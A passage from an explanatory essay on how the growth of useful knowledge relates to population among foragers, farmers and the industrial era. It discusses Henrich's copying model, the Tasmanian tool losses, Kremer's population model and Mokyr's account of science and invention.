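The formula combines a gain and a loss. The best of N people is better than the average person by about β·ln N, which is what learners gain by choosing the right person to copy. They lose α − 0.577β on average because they copy imperfectly. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the formula. Setting the result to zero and solving for N gives the number of learners at which skill neither rises nor falls:

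N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Mesoudi, in *Model 9*, an online tutorial, compares an easier and a harder skill, with β equal to 1 for both.

| | Easier skill (α = 7) | Harder skill (α = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Learners needed to maintain it | 616 | 4,550 |
| Change per generation with 5,000 learners | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| Change per generation with 1,000 learners | +0.5 | −1.5 |

If the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 1,000, the easier skill keeps improving but the harder one starts to decay. Simulations in *Chapter 13 Demography*, part of an online textbook, put the thresholds at about 639 learners for the easier skill and 4,806 for the harder one, close to the values the formula gives. A larger β lowers the threshold, because learners who make more varied mistakes are more likely to produce an improvement.

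Even the "easier" skill in this example is so hard that only about one learner in 1,100 matches the expert, and for the harder skill it is one in 8,100. If one learner in 20 could match the expert (α = 3), a dozen learners would be enough to maintain the skill. So it takes thousands of people to maintain a skill only when almost nobody masters it fully. In *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, Read and Andersson reject the model partly because they think it requires implausibly high levels of skill. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would measure α and β by having people learn to make ancient tools, which would be the best way to settle the dispute.

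### Do people copy the best?

Henrich's model assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person, though nobody can find and copy the single best arrow-maker in a whole population. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, a reply to Read, Henrich (2006) argued that this assumption works against his own conclusion. If skills decay even when everyone copies the best person, they should decay sooner when people choose less well.

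Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) answer in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the link between population and skill can disappear when people learn in other ways. In their simulations, the link disappeared when learners copied the most common behaviour or a parent, and it appeared only for some population sizes when learners copied people at random. Several field studies suggest that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents.

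Henrich, Boyd and colleagues interpret the same studies differently in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They agree that children learn from their parents first, but say that many later copy someone better. Among the Aka foragers of Central Africa, for example, people learn from great hunters and respected shamans. Henrich had already modeled a population in which a share p of learners copy the best person and the others copy their parents. This multiplies the whole formula by p, so skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same.

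This works only if children copy their parents with no average loss, which is hard to believe when copying experts is so unreliable. If they lose just as much, the highest level of skill depends mainly on the learners who copy the most skilled person. If half of all learners do so, the threshold for the easier skill rises from 616 to at most about 1,230. Henrich's conclusion therefore still holds in a weaker form, as long as a fair number of learners choose well whom to copy.

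### Tasmania

Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People had walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Mainland Australians had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, leaves out children and perhaps the old, and assumes that men and women learned different skills. That leaves 800 to 1,000 learners for each set of skills.

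Excavations at Rocky Cape, on Tasmania's north coast, found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. The model predicts this combination if stone tools were easier to make than bone tools.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up things that weren't worth the effort on a cold coast. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who ate similar food in an even colder place but had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous and had contact with larger populations to the north. The comparison is a good argument against the cold as an explanation, although the two places could differ in many other ways.

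Vaesen and colleagues object that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Later Tasmanians still made baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces, which were harder to make. Henrich's longer list consists of things that Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed". He included fishing, but the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals, so they may not be evidence that Tasmanians once fished.

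Henrich considers it just as puzzling if Tasmanians never had these tools. A small, isolated population should end up with simpler technology whether it loses tools or never develops them. But Henrich used the losses as evidence that people can forget skills when their numbers fall, and losing one simple tool is weak evidence of this. His best reply is that wear marks suggest people used some bone tools to make warm clothing, so the tools' disappearance may mean they had lost a more difficult craft.

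In the worked example, the harder skill also declines much faster than bone tools disappeared in Tasmania. After one generation, the average learner is worse than about 92% of the previous generation, whereas the bone tools took more than four thousand years to disappear. The model can produce such a slow decline if the number of learners is only just below the threshold, or if people keep changing to simpler versions of the tool, as Henrich supposes. In their reply to Vaesen, Henrich and colleagues left the discussion of Tasmania for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on it.

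### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a society to a brain in which people are the neurons. Ideas come from the connections between people, so a society can produce things that no member could have designed. They identify three influences on the rate of innovation, which correspond to the terms in Henrich's formula.

| Influence | Term | What could raise it |
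|---|---|---|
| Sociality: how many people learn from one another | N | marriage between groups, visits, trade |
| Fidelity: how accurately they copy | a lower α | longer childhoods, patient teachers, language |
| Variance: how much their results differ | β | tolerance of people who do things differently |

These influences can conflict. If everyone watches the same successful hunter, they will all hunt in roughly the same way, leaving fewer methods to choose from. Muthukrishna and Henrich conclude that there is an ideal amount of contact, but think real societies still have less.

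In his chapter on innovation, Henrich uses a simpler model to compare inventiveness with contact. Each person has a small chance of inventing something useful, and those who don't may learn it from others. Suppose one person in 20 invents a better fish trap, but everyone watches only one other person and learns from a trap-owner half the time. About 10% of people end up with the trap. In a second population, only one person in 1,000 invents it, but everyone watches five people, with the same chance of learning from each trap-owner. About 96% end up with it. The second group is 50 times less inventive, but each person who knows about the trap initially passes it on to more than one other person, so it spreads without more people having to invent it.

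Muthukrishna and Henrich also stress recombination, which Henrich's formula leaves out. A hunter who knows about spears and barbs can make a barbed spear. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. Most pairs are useless, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. Recombination could therefore make knowledge grow faster as it accumulates, unless people take too long to find the useful combinations.

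### Experiments with groups and teachers

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues reported an experiment in which people played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then watch what others in their group made. Larger groups preserved the original designs better, improved them more often, and were more likely to keep making both items.

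Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied how many people each learner could copy. In their first experiment, beginners used image-editing software to recreate a picture, then passed on what they had learned to the next group of beginners. After ten generations, learners with five teachers did much better than the first generation had, while those with one teacher did no better. The second experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when each learner had only one teacher. In the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

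These results support Henrich's mechanism, especially the decline in knot-tying, which resembles what he thinks happened in Tasmania. But learners with five teachers can either choose the best one, as in the formula, or combine what several of them know, and people in the image-editing experiment did both.

An experiment with paper planes gave the opposite result. Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) had 543 people make planes, some of whom could study planes by one, two or four people from the previous generation. Flight distances improved over the generations only for people who saw one earlier maker's plane. Those who saw more planes had better ones available but did not make good use of them, perhaps because they had too much to remember. A paper plane is also easy to test and adjust alone, whereas Henrich's model concerns skills that are hard to work out without help.

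All four experiments used groups much smaller than the populations the theory describes. They can show that people learn better from several teachers than from one, but a group of 16 is too small to show whether a skill needs 600 learners or 5,000.

### Toolkits and population

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten societies on Pacific islands. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But the relation is loose. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, while Tikopia, with 1,500, had 22. Hawaii had 250 times Malekula's population but only five and a half times as many kinds of tool, so the effect of population size seems to weaken as populations grow, as it does in Henrich's formula.

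These islanders farmed as well as fished, so they are indirect evidence about foragers. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible influence, such as mobility or the risk of going hungry. Two, including Kline and Boyd's, found that larger populations had more complex technology. The other six did not, and four of those found that complexity was related only to environmental risk. Neither of the two supporting studies accounted for specialists, who tend to be more common in larger societies and get better at a craft by spending more time on it.

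Henrich and colleagues replied that the negative studies had used the wrong population counts. The model depends on how many people share information, and foragers who visit other groups can learn from far more people than a census of their own group would include. Kim Hill and colleagues (2014) interviewed Ache foragers in Paraguay and Hadza foragers in Tanzania, and estimated that a man would see more than 300 other men making tools in his lifetime, whereas a male chimpanzee meets only about 20 other males.

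This reply is reasonable, because Henrich's definition of N included contact from the beginning. But it also weakens the positive studies, which used population figures too. Islands are a better test because the sea limits contact, which is a reason to give Kline and Boyd's result extra weight despite the small sample. On present evidence, contact with more people probably helped foragers keep difficult skills, but differences in their technology often had other causes.

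### When cumulative culture began

Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) looked for the start of cumulative culture in stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. They counted the steps needed to make each kind of tool. For comparison, tools made by apes and by people without training took up to six steps. Until about 1.8 million years ago, early humans used two to four steps. For the next 1.2 million years they used four to seven, only slightly more than people could manage without inherited know-how. From about 600,000 years ago, some methods took as many as 18, so Paige and Perreault date cumulative culture to around that time.

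A late start for cumulative culture fits badly with a single foraging mode that began two million years ago. At one doubling every 230,000 years, about six of the era's eight or nine doublings would have happened before cumulative culture began. Something else, such as larger brains or migration into new land, would have to explain most of the growth, and it would be a strange coincidence if it had produced the same growth rate as cumulative culture did later.

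But the date is probably a minimum. Wood, hide and plant fibre rarely survive, and people may have passed on complicated ways of cooking or trapping long before they made complicated stone tools. Some parts of the mechanism are older still. Henrich cites work by Carel van Schaik and colleagues, which found that great ape groups had more learned habits when their members spent more time with animals outside their close family.

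The learners also changed. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that better know-how provided more food, which supported larger brains, which could in turn hold more know-how. Human brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. If they are right, α must have fallen for many skills during the foraging era. The foragers of two million years ago and those of 20,000 years ago may have had very different abilities to learn.

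### Does the model predict steady growth?

In Henrich's formula, as Mesoudi notes, skill rises or falls by the same amount in every generation if the number of learners is fixed. Skill therefore changes linearly, and the formula does not naturally lead to exponential growth. Predicting population growth also requires assuming how many more people each improvement can support.

If each extra unit of skill raises the population by the same percentage, the population's growth rate is proportional to −α + β(0.577 + ln N), which rises with N. For the easier skill in the table, Hanson's increase from 10,000 foragers to 4 million would have raised this expression from 2.8 to 8.8, making the growth rate about three times as high, if everyone had been in contact and learning the skill. If each extra unit of skill instead supports the same number of extra people, the growth rate falls as the population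 grows. Steady exponential growth requires a relationship between these two, much as the idea production function requires λ and φ to add up to 1.

Mesoudi suggests a more realistic version in which more advanced skills are harder to copy. Each increase in skill then raises α, until imperfect copying cancels the benefit of learning from the most skilled person. Skill stops rising at a level that depends on how many people are in contact. Progress would come in bursts, when groups met or a better climate supported more people, and some of it would disappear when groups lost touch.

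Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, expected population and technology to reinforce each other along a stable growth path. They thought this roughly described the period since the last ice age, but found the earlier record a "great puzzle", because large-brained people had lived for perhaps 150,000 years with little innovation. One explanation they suggested is that better weapons let hunters multiply until they overhunted their prey, after which both population and technology collapsed.

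Repeated losses like these would help explain why forager populations grew so slowly. If a generation lasts 25 years, the forager population in Hanson's estimates took about 9,000 generations to double. In Henrich's model, a difficult skill can improve or decay greatly within ten generations. This mechanism could produce such slow average growth if gains and losses almost cancelled out over hundreds of thousands of years, but then the average would be a poor measure of how fast foragers learned when conditions were good.

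## How did knowledge grow in farming societies?

Farmers improved their crops, animals, tools and methods a little at a time, and most of these improvements let more people live on the same land. A larger population could then find further improvements. If knowledge grew in this way, growth should have kept speeding up throughout the farming era, which conflicts with the view that farming was a single mode with a steady growth rate.

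### What farming changed about learning

Farmers store part of their knowledge in seed, whereas a forager's skill at making arrows lasts only as long as someone copies it well. Someone who notices a wheat plant with larger grains can save and sow them, and the next generation will mostly resemble its parent even if nobody understands why. If each grain yields five and the whole harvest is resown every year, one grain becomes nearly ten million in ten years. A neighbour can get the improvement by borrowing a sack of seed, without learning how to choose plants. In terms of Henrich's model, breeding sharply reduces what learners lose through imperfect copying.

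People who often move camp can own only what they can carry, but villagers can keep kilns, looms and heavy grindstones. Because villagers sow the same fields every year, they can also compare each year's method with the previous one. Metal tools outlast their makers, so a smith can study a good sickle from a distant town. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that draft animals, metallurgy, writing and cities all appeared within the last 10,000 years, after tens of thousands of years of very slow progress.

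Farmers can also feed people who produce no food. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Ashraf and Galor adopt Jared Diamond's argument that such people were essential to the development of writing, science and cities, so that societies that farmed earlier had a head start. They compared 143 modern countries using rough scores for the technology people there had in AD 1000. The communications score, for example, depends on whether people had true writing, only non-written records such as memory aids, or neither. A 1% longer history of farming went with scores about 0.4% higher for communications and transport, but only 0.07% higher for pottery and metalworking. This shows that societies that farmed earlier tended to have more advanced technology, but not that people freed from producing food were the reason.

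Denser settlement gave everyone more people to learn from. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) uses an average density of about 0.03 people per square kilometre for 10,000 BC. At that density, a person had fewer than 40 others within 20 kilometres. At the average density of Eurasia and Africa in 1500, a person had about 6,000 others within that distance.

According to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, changes in climate pushed foragers to settle and then to farm, but once people had domesticated plants and animals, innovation continued without further climate shocks. Each of the channels above could help explain this. They could also make learning faster as populations grew, which would make a constant growth rate harder to explain.

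### Why farmers multiplied but did not get richer

In Ashraf and Galor's version of the Malthusian account, every adult spends a fixed share of income on children. Suppose the share is a quarter and raising a child takes five sacks of grain. (The model simplifies by giving each child one parent.) An adult with 20 sacks can raise one child, so the population stays the same. If a better plough raises income to 24 sacks, each adult raises 1.2 children. The population then grows until income is back at 20 sacks.

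Long-run income is therefore the cost of a child divided by the share of income that people spend on children, or 5 / 0.25 = 20 sacks. Technology is not in the formula, so it changes only how many people can live on 20 sacks each.

Ashraf and Galor tested this by using how long ago each country's people took up farming as a stand-in for their technology. In 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% more people per square kilometre, but only 0.16% more income per head, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better farmland also had a much larger effect on population density than on income per head.

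A third factor might have caused both early farming and dense population. To address this, researchers used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication that each region had in prehistory. These species should have affected later population only by influencing when farming began. The estimated effect on density, now for 96 countries, rose to about 2.1%. There were too few income figures to repeat the test for income.

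With only 31 countries, the margin of error allows an effect on income of up to about 0.4%, so farmers with better technology may have been somewhat richer. The income figures, which come from Maddison, are also partly conjecture. But the effect on density is so much larger that population looks like a reasonable guide to the technology of farming societies.

### Kremer's model

Kremer begins with an equation for output:

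Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α, which is unrelated to the α in Henrich's formula, measures how strongly output responds to extra labour. Kremer takes it to be about two-thirds. Because everyone works on the same land, doubling the population then raises output by only 59%, and output per person falls by 21%.

Setting the fixed amount of land equal to 1 and dividing by p gives income per person, y = A · p^(α−1). If Malthusian conditions hold income at a level m, the population must be:

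p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so doubling technology multiplies the population by eight. Hanson's 7.5 doublings of the farming population would then require only 2.5 doublings of technology. The same land and labour would have produced between five and six times as much at the end of the era as at the beginning.

Ashraf and Galor put technology into their equation differently, so that doubling it only doubles the population. Both versions can describe the same harvests. We can therefore use population to judge which society had more useful knowledge, but how fast that knowledge grew depends on the unit we choose to measure it in. Population is also a poor measure of knowledge that didn't help to feed anyone, such as most of Greek geometry.

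The second part of the model concerns ideas. Working out how to build a plough takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million will use it. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. If g is each person's contribution, then:

growth of A = g · p

By the population formula, p grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as A, which gives:

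growth of p = g · p / (1−α)

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. If a population of 10 million grows by 0.01% a year, one of 100 million will grow by 0.1%.

### Five regions separated by the sea

Kremer tested the model on several human populations that were separated by rising seas at the end of the last ice age and stayed apart until about 1500. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more people and should have produced more ideas.

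| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Prediction of the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to fit it) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | none | 0 | not calculated |

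The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. Eurasia and Africa came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. Flinders Island, near Tasmania, came last, and its people died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If land area made no difference, the chance of the two rankings matching exactly would be 1 in 120.

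Land area might also matter for other reasons. Diamond argued that the size of a continent affected when farming began and how it spread, and that some regions had far more species worth domesticating. The test can't separate the effect of having more inventors from the effect of having better plants and animals. The people of Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island were foragers, so only two regions can be used to judge how knowledge grew among farmers.

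The model also predicts the size of the differences poorly. The Americas had more than six times the predicted density. Kremer could raise the prediction to about 0.2 people per square kilometre by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. But most other estimates of the American population are higher than the one in the table, which would widen the gap again.

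The fitted model does worse on timing. For it to reach the right density by 1500, the population of Eurasia and Africa must be growing by nearly 1.4% a year at that date and have doubled in the previous 73 years. In Kremer's table, the world's population grew by about 0.25% a year over the following century. The regional evidence supports the claim that isolation and small numbers held people back, but not that growth was strictly proportional to population.

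### Why steady growth needs a balance

The idea production function allows for duplicated effort and for ideas getting easier or harder to find. With everyone looking for ideas, it becomes:

growth of A = δ · p^λ · A^(φ−1)

Under Malthusian conditions, A is proportional to p^(1−α). Substituting this for A shows that the growth rate of population is proportional to:

p^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

Growth is steady only if this exponent is zero, which requires:

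λ/(1−α) + φ = 1

(The simpler condition, that λ and φ add up to 1, holds when population is proportional to knowledge. Here, with α at two-thirds, population rises with the cube of technology.)

Jones sets λ to three-quarters and φ to a half. With α at two-thirds, the left-hand side is 2.75, far above 1. The exponent on population is about 0.58, so the growth rate would have risen about 21-fold over 7.5 doublings of population.

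Growth would be steady with φ unchanged if λ were one-sixth, so that twice as many people added only 12% more to technology each year. It would also be steady with λ unchanged if φ were −1.25, so that each doubling of technology cut by more than half what the same number of people could add. As with the simpler condition, the balance only has to be approximate. But an exponent of just 0.13 would double the growth rate over the whole era, and nothing in the model explains why farming societies would have stayed within such a narrow range.

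Jones shows that with an exact balance, technology and population would go on growing, but income per head would settle at a constant level and there would never be an industrial revolution. If farming was a steady mode, industry therefore needs a separate cause, as Hanson supposes. If the left-hand side is above 1, the growth of knowledge among farmers can eventually lead to industry by itself, although Jones had to add outside changes, such as better rewards for inventors, to match the population record.

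### Did growth speed up among farmers?

Kremer thought that population growth sped up during the farming era. In his table, the world's population grew by an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. But the first average includes five thousand years of almost no growth. Between 5000 BC and AD 1, the average was 0.07%, about the same as afterwards.

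The same table gives these growth rates for shorter periods:

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 to 3000 BC | 5 to 14 | 0.05% |
| 3000 to 1000 BC | 14 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |

The population was nearly 40 times larger in the last period than in the first, but its growth rate had less than doubled. Kremer found that, over the whole of history, each extra billion people went with about 0.5 percentage points more growth. On that basis, the first period's population of roughly nine million should have grown by only 0.005% a year, a tenth of the rate in the table. Kremer noticed some signs of a break around 200 BC and suggested that earlier populations may have grown partly by settling new land.

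A milder acceleration is harder to rule out. If there were 425 million people in 1500, growing by 0.25% a year, strict proportionality implies about 25 million people in 5000 BC. That is five times the standard figure, though still fewer than Blaxter's disputed estimate. Jones's values give about 8 million, which is close enough to 5 million given the likely errors. But they also imply that the population grew at least three times as fast in the first millennium AD as it actually did.

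Steady growth therefore describes this table rather well from 5000 BC onwards, but the table may be less reliable than it looks. Its populations for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BC are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million. They roughly double every thousand years, which suggests that gaps were filled using a rule rather than measurements. Kremer recognised that if McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps by assuming exponential growth, the figures would be biased towards steady growth.

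### Limits on the spread of ideas

Slow spread of ideas wouldn't by itself keep growth steady. A defender of the steady mode could reply that more people don't produce faster growth if they can't learn of one another's ideas, but a delay only reduces the number of people whose ideas are available. Suppose an invention takes 1,000 years to spread across the farming world. At 0.08% growth a year, the population 1,000 years earlier was about 45% of its current size, so farmers would benefit from the ideas of roughly half as many people. That number would still rise as the population grew, and growth would still speed up. Open Philanthropy notes that the time people need to adopt innovations would keep an accelerating economy from reaching infinite size, though it could still become enormous.

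A limit on how many people each farmer can learn from would better explain constant growth. If every village learns from a fixed number of people, whatever the world's population, and each idea improves technology by a fixed percentage, then technology grows at a constant rate. Anything that let villages learn from more people would raise that rate and begin a faster mode. Assuming a fixed percentage amounts to setting φ at exactly 1, which is also a special case, but this explanation doesn't require population and the difficulty of finding ideas to offset each other.

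This might describe peasants who learned from their parents and a few neighbours. It is less convincing for merchants, smiths or anyone in a growing city. Kremer cites the economist Simon Kuznets's view that larger populations make each person more inventive, because they allow more intellectual contact and specialisation.

Ashraf and Galor's results also suggest that ideas spread between societies. The average country in their sample began farming about 4,900 years before the year 2000. If each country's population had grown independently by 0.08% a year since farming began there, a country that started 49 years (1%) earlier would have been about 4% more densely populated. They found an effect of only 1.1% to 2.1%, depending on the method. With the method that gives the higher estimate, the effect fell from about 3.5% in AD 1 to 2.1% in 1500, so late starters were catching up. Ashraf and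 Galor attribute this to diminishing returns from the first farming breakthroughs, but latecomers copying established farmers would produce the same pattern.

### Lost techniques and long stagnation

Farming societies sometimes lost knowledge on a large scale. After palaces across Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, people there stopped using the Linear B script and left almost no writing for about four centuries. Potters in much of Britain gave up the wheel after Roman rule ended. By the first century BC, Greek craftsmen had built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device for calculating the positions of the sun and moon, but archaeologists have found nothing as complex from the following thousand years.

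Populations could also stagnate for centuries. In Kremer's regional figures, Europe had 36 million people in AD 200, fell to 26 million by 600, and returned to 36 million only in 1000. China had 63 million in 200 and did not pass that number until about 1000. In England, productivity seems to have hardly grown before 1600.

Population can fall without people forgetting anything. Europe's population fell from 79 million in 1300 to 60 million in 1400, mainly because of the Black Death, but recovered to 81 million by 1500. The survivors still knew how to farm the empty land. The much slower recovery after AD 200 is easier to explain if people had also lost techniques, trade or the institutions that made the techniques useful, although repeated epidemics may have contributed.

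Losses could slow growth without making it steady. If societies forget the same percentage of their technology every year, growth is slower by a constant amount but still speeds up as population rises. For steady growth, the percentage lost would have to increase as societies got larger. This could have happened, since epidemics spread more easily through dense populations and the collapse of a large state disrupts more people. But the percentage would have had to increase at just the right pace to offset the extra inventors. Kremer also modeled this forgetting and thought it might explain stagnation or extinction in small isolated groups but mattered little for the world as a whole.

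### Was a connected network decisive?

Hanson, in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, credits the farming speed-up to separate networks of travel, trade and conquest joining together. Simple network theory shows how this could happen suddenly. If thousands of villages are linked at random and average less than one link each, an idea can reach only a small cluster. At an average of 1.5 links, about 58% of the villages belong to a single network, and at two links about 80% do. Real villages mostly deal with their neighbours, which changes these numbers, but there is still a threshold.

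Isolation clearly held farming societies back. According to Kremer, Britain fell behind after the sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BC. Immigrants brought farming there around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Ashraf and Galor found that in 1500, a country with all its land within 100 kilometres of a coast or river would have been about two and a half times as densely populated as an otherwise similar country with none. They attribute this to trade, towns and the spread of technology. Rivers also provide fish and water for crops, so contact may explain only part of the difference.

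The timing fits Hanson's explanation fairly well. In Kremer's table, world population grew by less than 0.005% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BC, although people in several regions had begun to farm. Growth rose to 0.03% a year in the next thousand years and 0.07% in the thousand after that, around when Childe thought people had developed wheeled carts and sailing boats. But the first farmers may have been too few to affect the world total, and foragers often visited other groups, so they were hardly isolated.

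A connected network could explain why farming societies grew faster than foragers, but it doesn't by itself explain why their growth was steady. Once most villages belonged to the network, new links would have added little, but its population kept rising. In Kremer's model, those extra people would have sped up growth further. Hanson therefore needs another reason why growth didn't accelerate, such as a limit on how many people each farmer could learn from.

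## What did organised research change in the industrial era?

Organised research brought people who studied nature into regular contact with people who made things. It later turned the search for new ideas into a paid occupation that could grow faster than the population. The contact helps explain why eighteenth-century inventions kept leading to new ones. Growth since then has stayed fairly steady largely because the number of researchers kept rising, while each further percentage gain in productivity took more research than the last.

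### Knowing how and knowing why

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something. Its basic unit is the technique, which *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (Mokyr, 2016) compares to a recipe. Propositional knowledge is knowing facts and regularities about nature, including why a recipe works. A brewer may know from experience how warm to keep the vat, but not why a batch has turned sour. Someone who knows that yeast makes the alcohol and that other microbes spoil the beer can look for the source of the contamination.

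*From stagnation to sustained growth* (Nobel Prize, 2025) says that inventors before the Industrial Revolution mostly knew that something worked but not why. This made it hard to build on what they knew, and they wasted effort on projects that better theory would have ruled out, such as perpetual motion machines.

Mokyr argues that each kind of knowledge then began to produce more of the other. His Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), gives the steam engine as an example. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643. Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump that let people experiment with that pressure, and Denis Papin later made a model steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines by letting the atmosphere push a piston into a partial vacuum.

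In medicine, the same process took more than 300 years. Girolamo Fracastoro proposed in 1546 that tiny organisms cause infections, and in 1687 Giovanni Bonomo blamed a skin disease on living creatures he had seen through a microscope. As Mokyr (2017) recounts in *Culture, Growth, and Economic Thought*, neither could prove his case, and most doctors went on believing that disease came from an imbalance of bodily fluids. Early microscopes gave blurred images with false colours. Joseph Jackson Lister largely solved that problem in 1830, and by the last third of the century researchers had enough evidence to convince the medical profession. Mokyr calls knowledge "tight" when experts agree on it with confidence, which makes other people more willing to act on it.

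### Cheaper access to what others knew

Knowledge that one person keeps secret does little for the economy. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2005) uses the term "access cost" for the money and effort it takes to learn something that somebody else already knows. For example, a potter who wants to stop her glazes from cracking has to find out whether anyone knows the answer, locate that person or a book, pay or travel to learn it, and decide whether to believe it.

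Knowledge became easier to get in Europe in the century or so before industry took off. Francis Walkingame's arithmetic textbook for craftsmen and students went through 18 editions between 1751 and 1783, each of 5,000 to 10,000 copies. Encyclopedias arranged knowledge alphabetically, so readers could look something up without knowing whom to ask. Travel also became faster. A coach from London to Edinburgh took 10 to 12 days in the mid-1750s and less than two days by 1836.

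Scholars also had a reason to share what they found, because being the first to publish a discovery earned them a reputation. Publication also let others check their work. Their correspondence across borders formed a network they called the Republic of Letters. Europe's many rival states helped to protect this network. *Ideas and Economic Growth*, Kling's review of Mokyr's book *A Culture of Growth*, explains that a scholar whose ideas offended one ruler could look for refuge or a patron in another state.

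In the eighteenth century, perhaps 10,000 to 12,000 men belonged to learned societies with some interest in science. Many of these societies were little more than drinking clubs, but some put scientists in touch with manufacturers. The Lunar Society of Birmingham included the chemist Joseph Priestley, the engineer James Watt and the potter Josiah Wedgwood. In 1776 Wedgwood consulted another member, the chemist James Keir, about heating glassy materials, and they found a way to reduce the streaks that spoiled glass.

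Hanson thinks that Latin helped distant experts to share techniques. But according to Mokyr, Latin died out in new books between Newton's *Principia* of 1687 and Lavoisier's chemistry textbook of 1789, just as access to knowledge was improving. Translators took over its role, often quickly and even when their countries were at war. Latin may have helped to connect experts in the first place, but industry grew largely without it.

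Mokyr estimates that the people who advanced technology in industrialising Europe numbered in the thousands, or perhaps a few tens of thousands. Europe's industrial growth could therefore begin with a small group of inventors, who could achieve more once they could easily find one another's results.

### Inventors who knew little science

Most of the famous early inventors were not scientists. James Hargreaves, who built the spinning jenny, was a weaver, and Richard Arkwright, who developed the water-powered spinning frame, had been a barber and wigmaker. Mokyr cites a survey of 498 applied scientists and engineers born between 1700 and 1850, which found that about two-thirds had no university education. He also cites the historian John Harris, who argued that French steelmaking lagged partly because its owners relied on scientists, whose advice was first misleading and later useless.

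Steam engines drew more on science than spinning machines did, though it's hard to say how much. Mokyr thinks Newcomen must have seen Papin's sketches, which appeared in the Royal Society's journal, but this is an inference.

Mokyr concedes that many important advances early in the Industrial Revolution owed little to science directly, but argues that improvements based only on practice would have run into diminishing returns. People had spread good methods and learned by doing many times before, and growth had always faded. He also thinks his critics define science too narrowly. Much eighteenth-century research consisted of counting, classifying and cataloguing things that nobody yet understood. Engineers could use measurements of the strength of materials or the output of different water wheels without a theory to explain them.

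The argument about diminishing returns is the stronger part of this reply, because it can be checked against what happened next. By the nineteenth century, inventors relied on science more often. In 1828 James Neilson, who had learned how much gases expand when heated, persuaded Scottish ironmasters to blow hot air into their furnaces, which saved a lot of fuel. Electricity and synthetic chemicals came later and depended on science much more. The broad definition of propositional knowledge is less helpful. If it includes any organised list of what works, then almost every careful craftsman had some, and it is hard to imagine evidence against Mokyr's account.

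The economic historian Robert Allen attributes Britain's lead to its high wages, cheap coal and large export markets. High wages made it profitable to replace spinners with machines, and cheap coal made inefficient early engines affordable to run. This explains well why people first used these machines in Britain. It explains less well why invention continued for two centuries and spread to countries with different wages and fuels, which is what Mokyr mainly wants to explain.

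### When English productivity began to grow

If learned societies started modern growth, productivity should have begun to rise after they were founded. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson tested this timing for England from 1250 to 1870. They couldn't rely on wages alone, because wages also rose after epidemics such as the Black Death.

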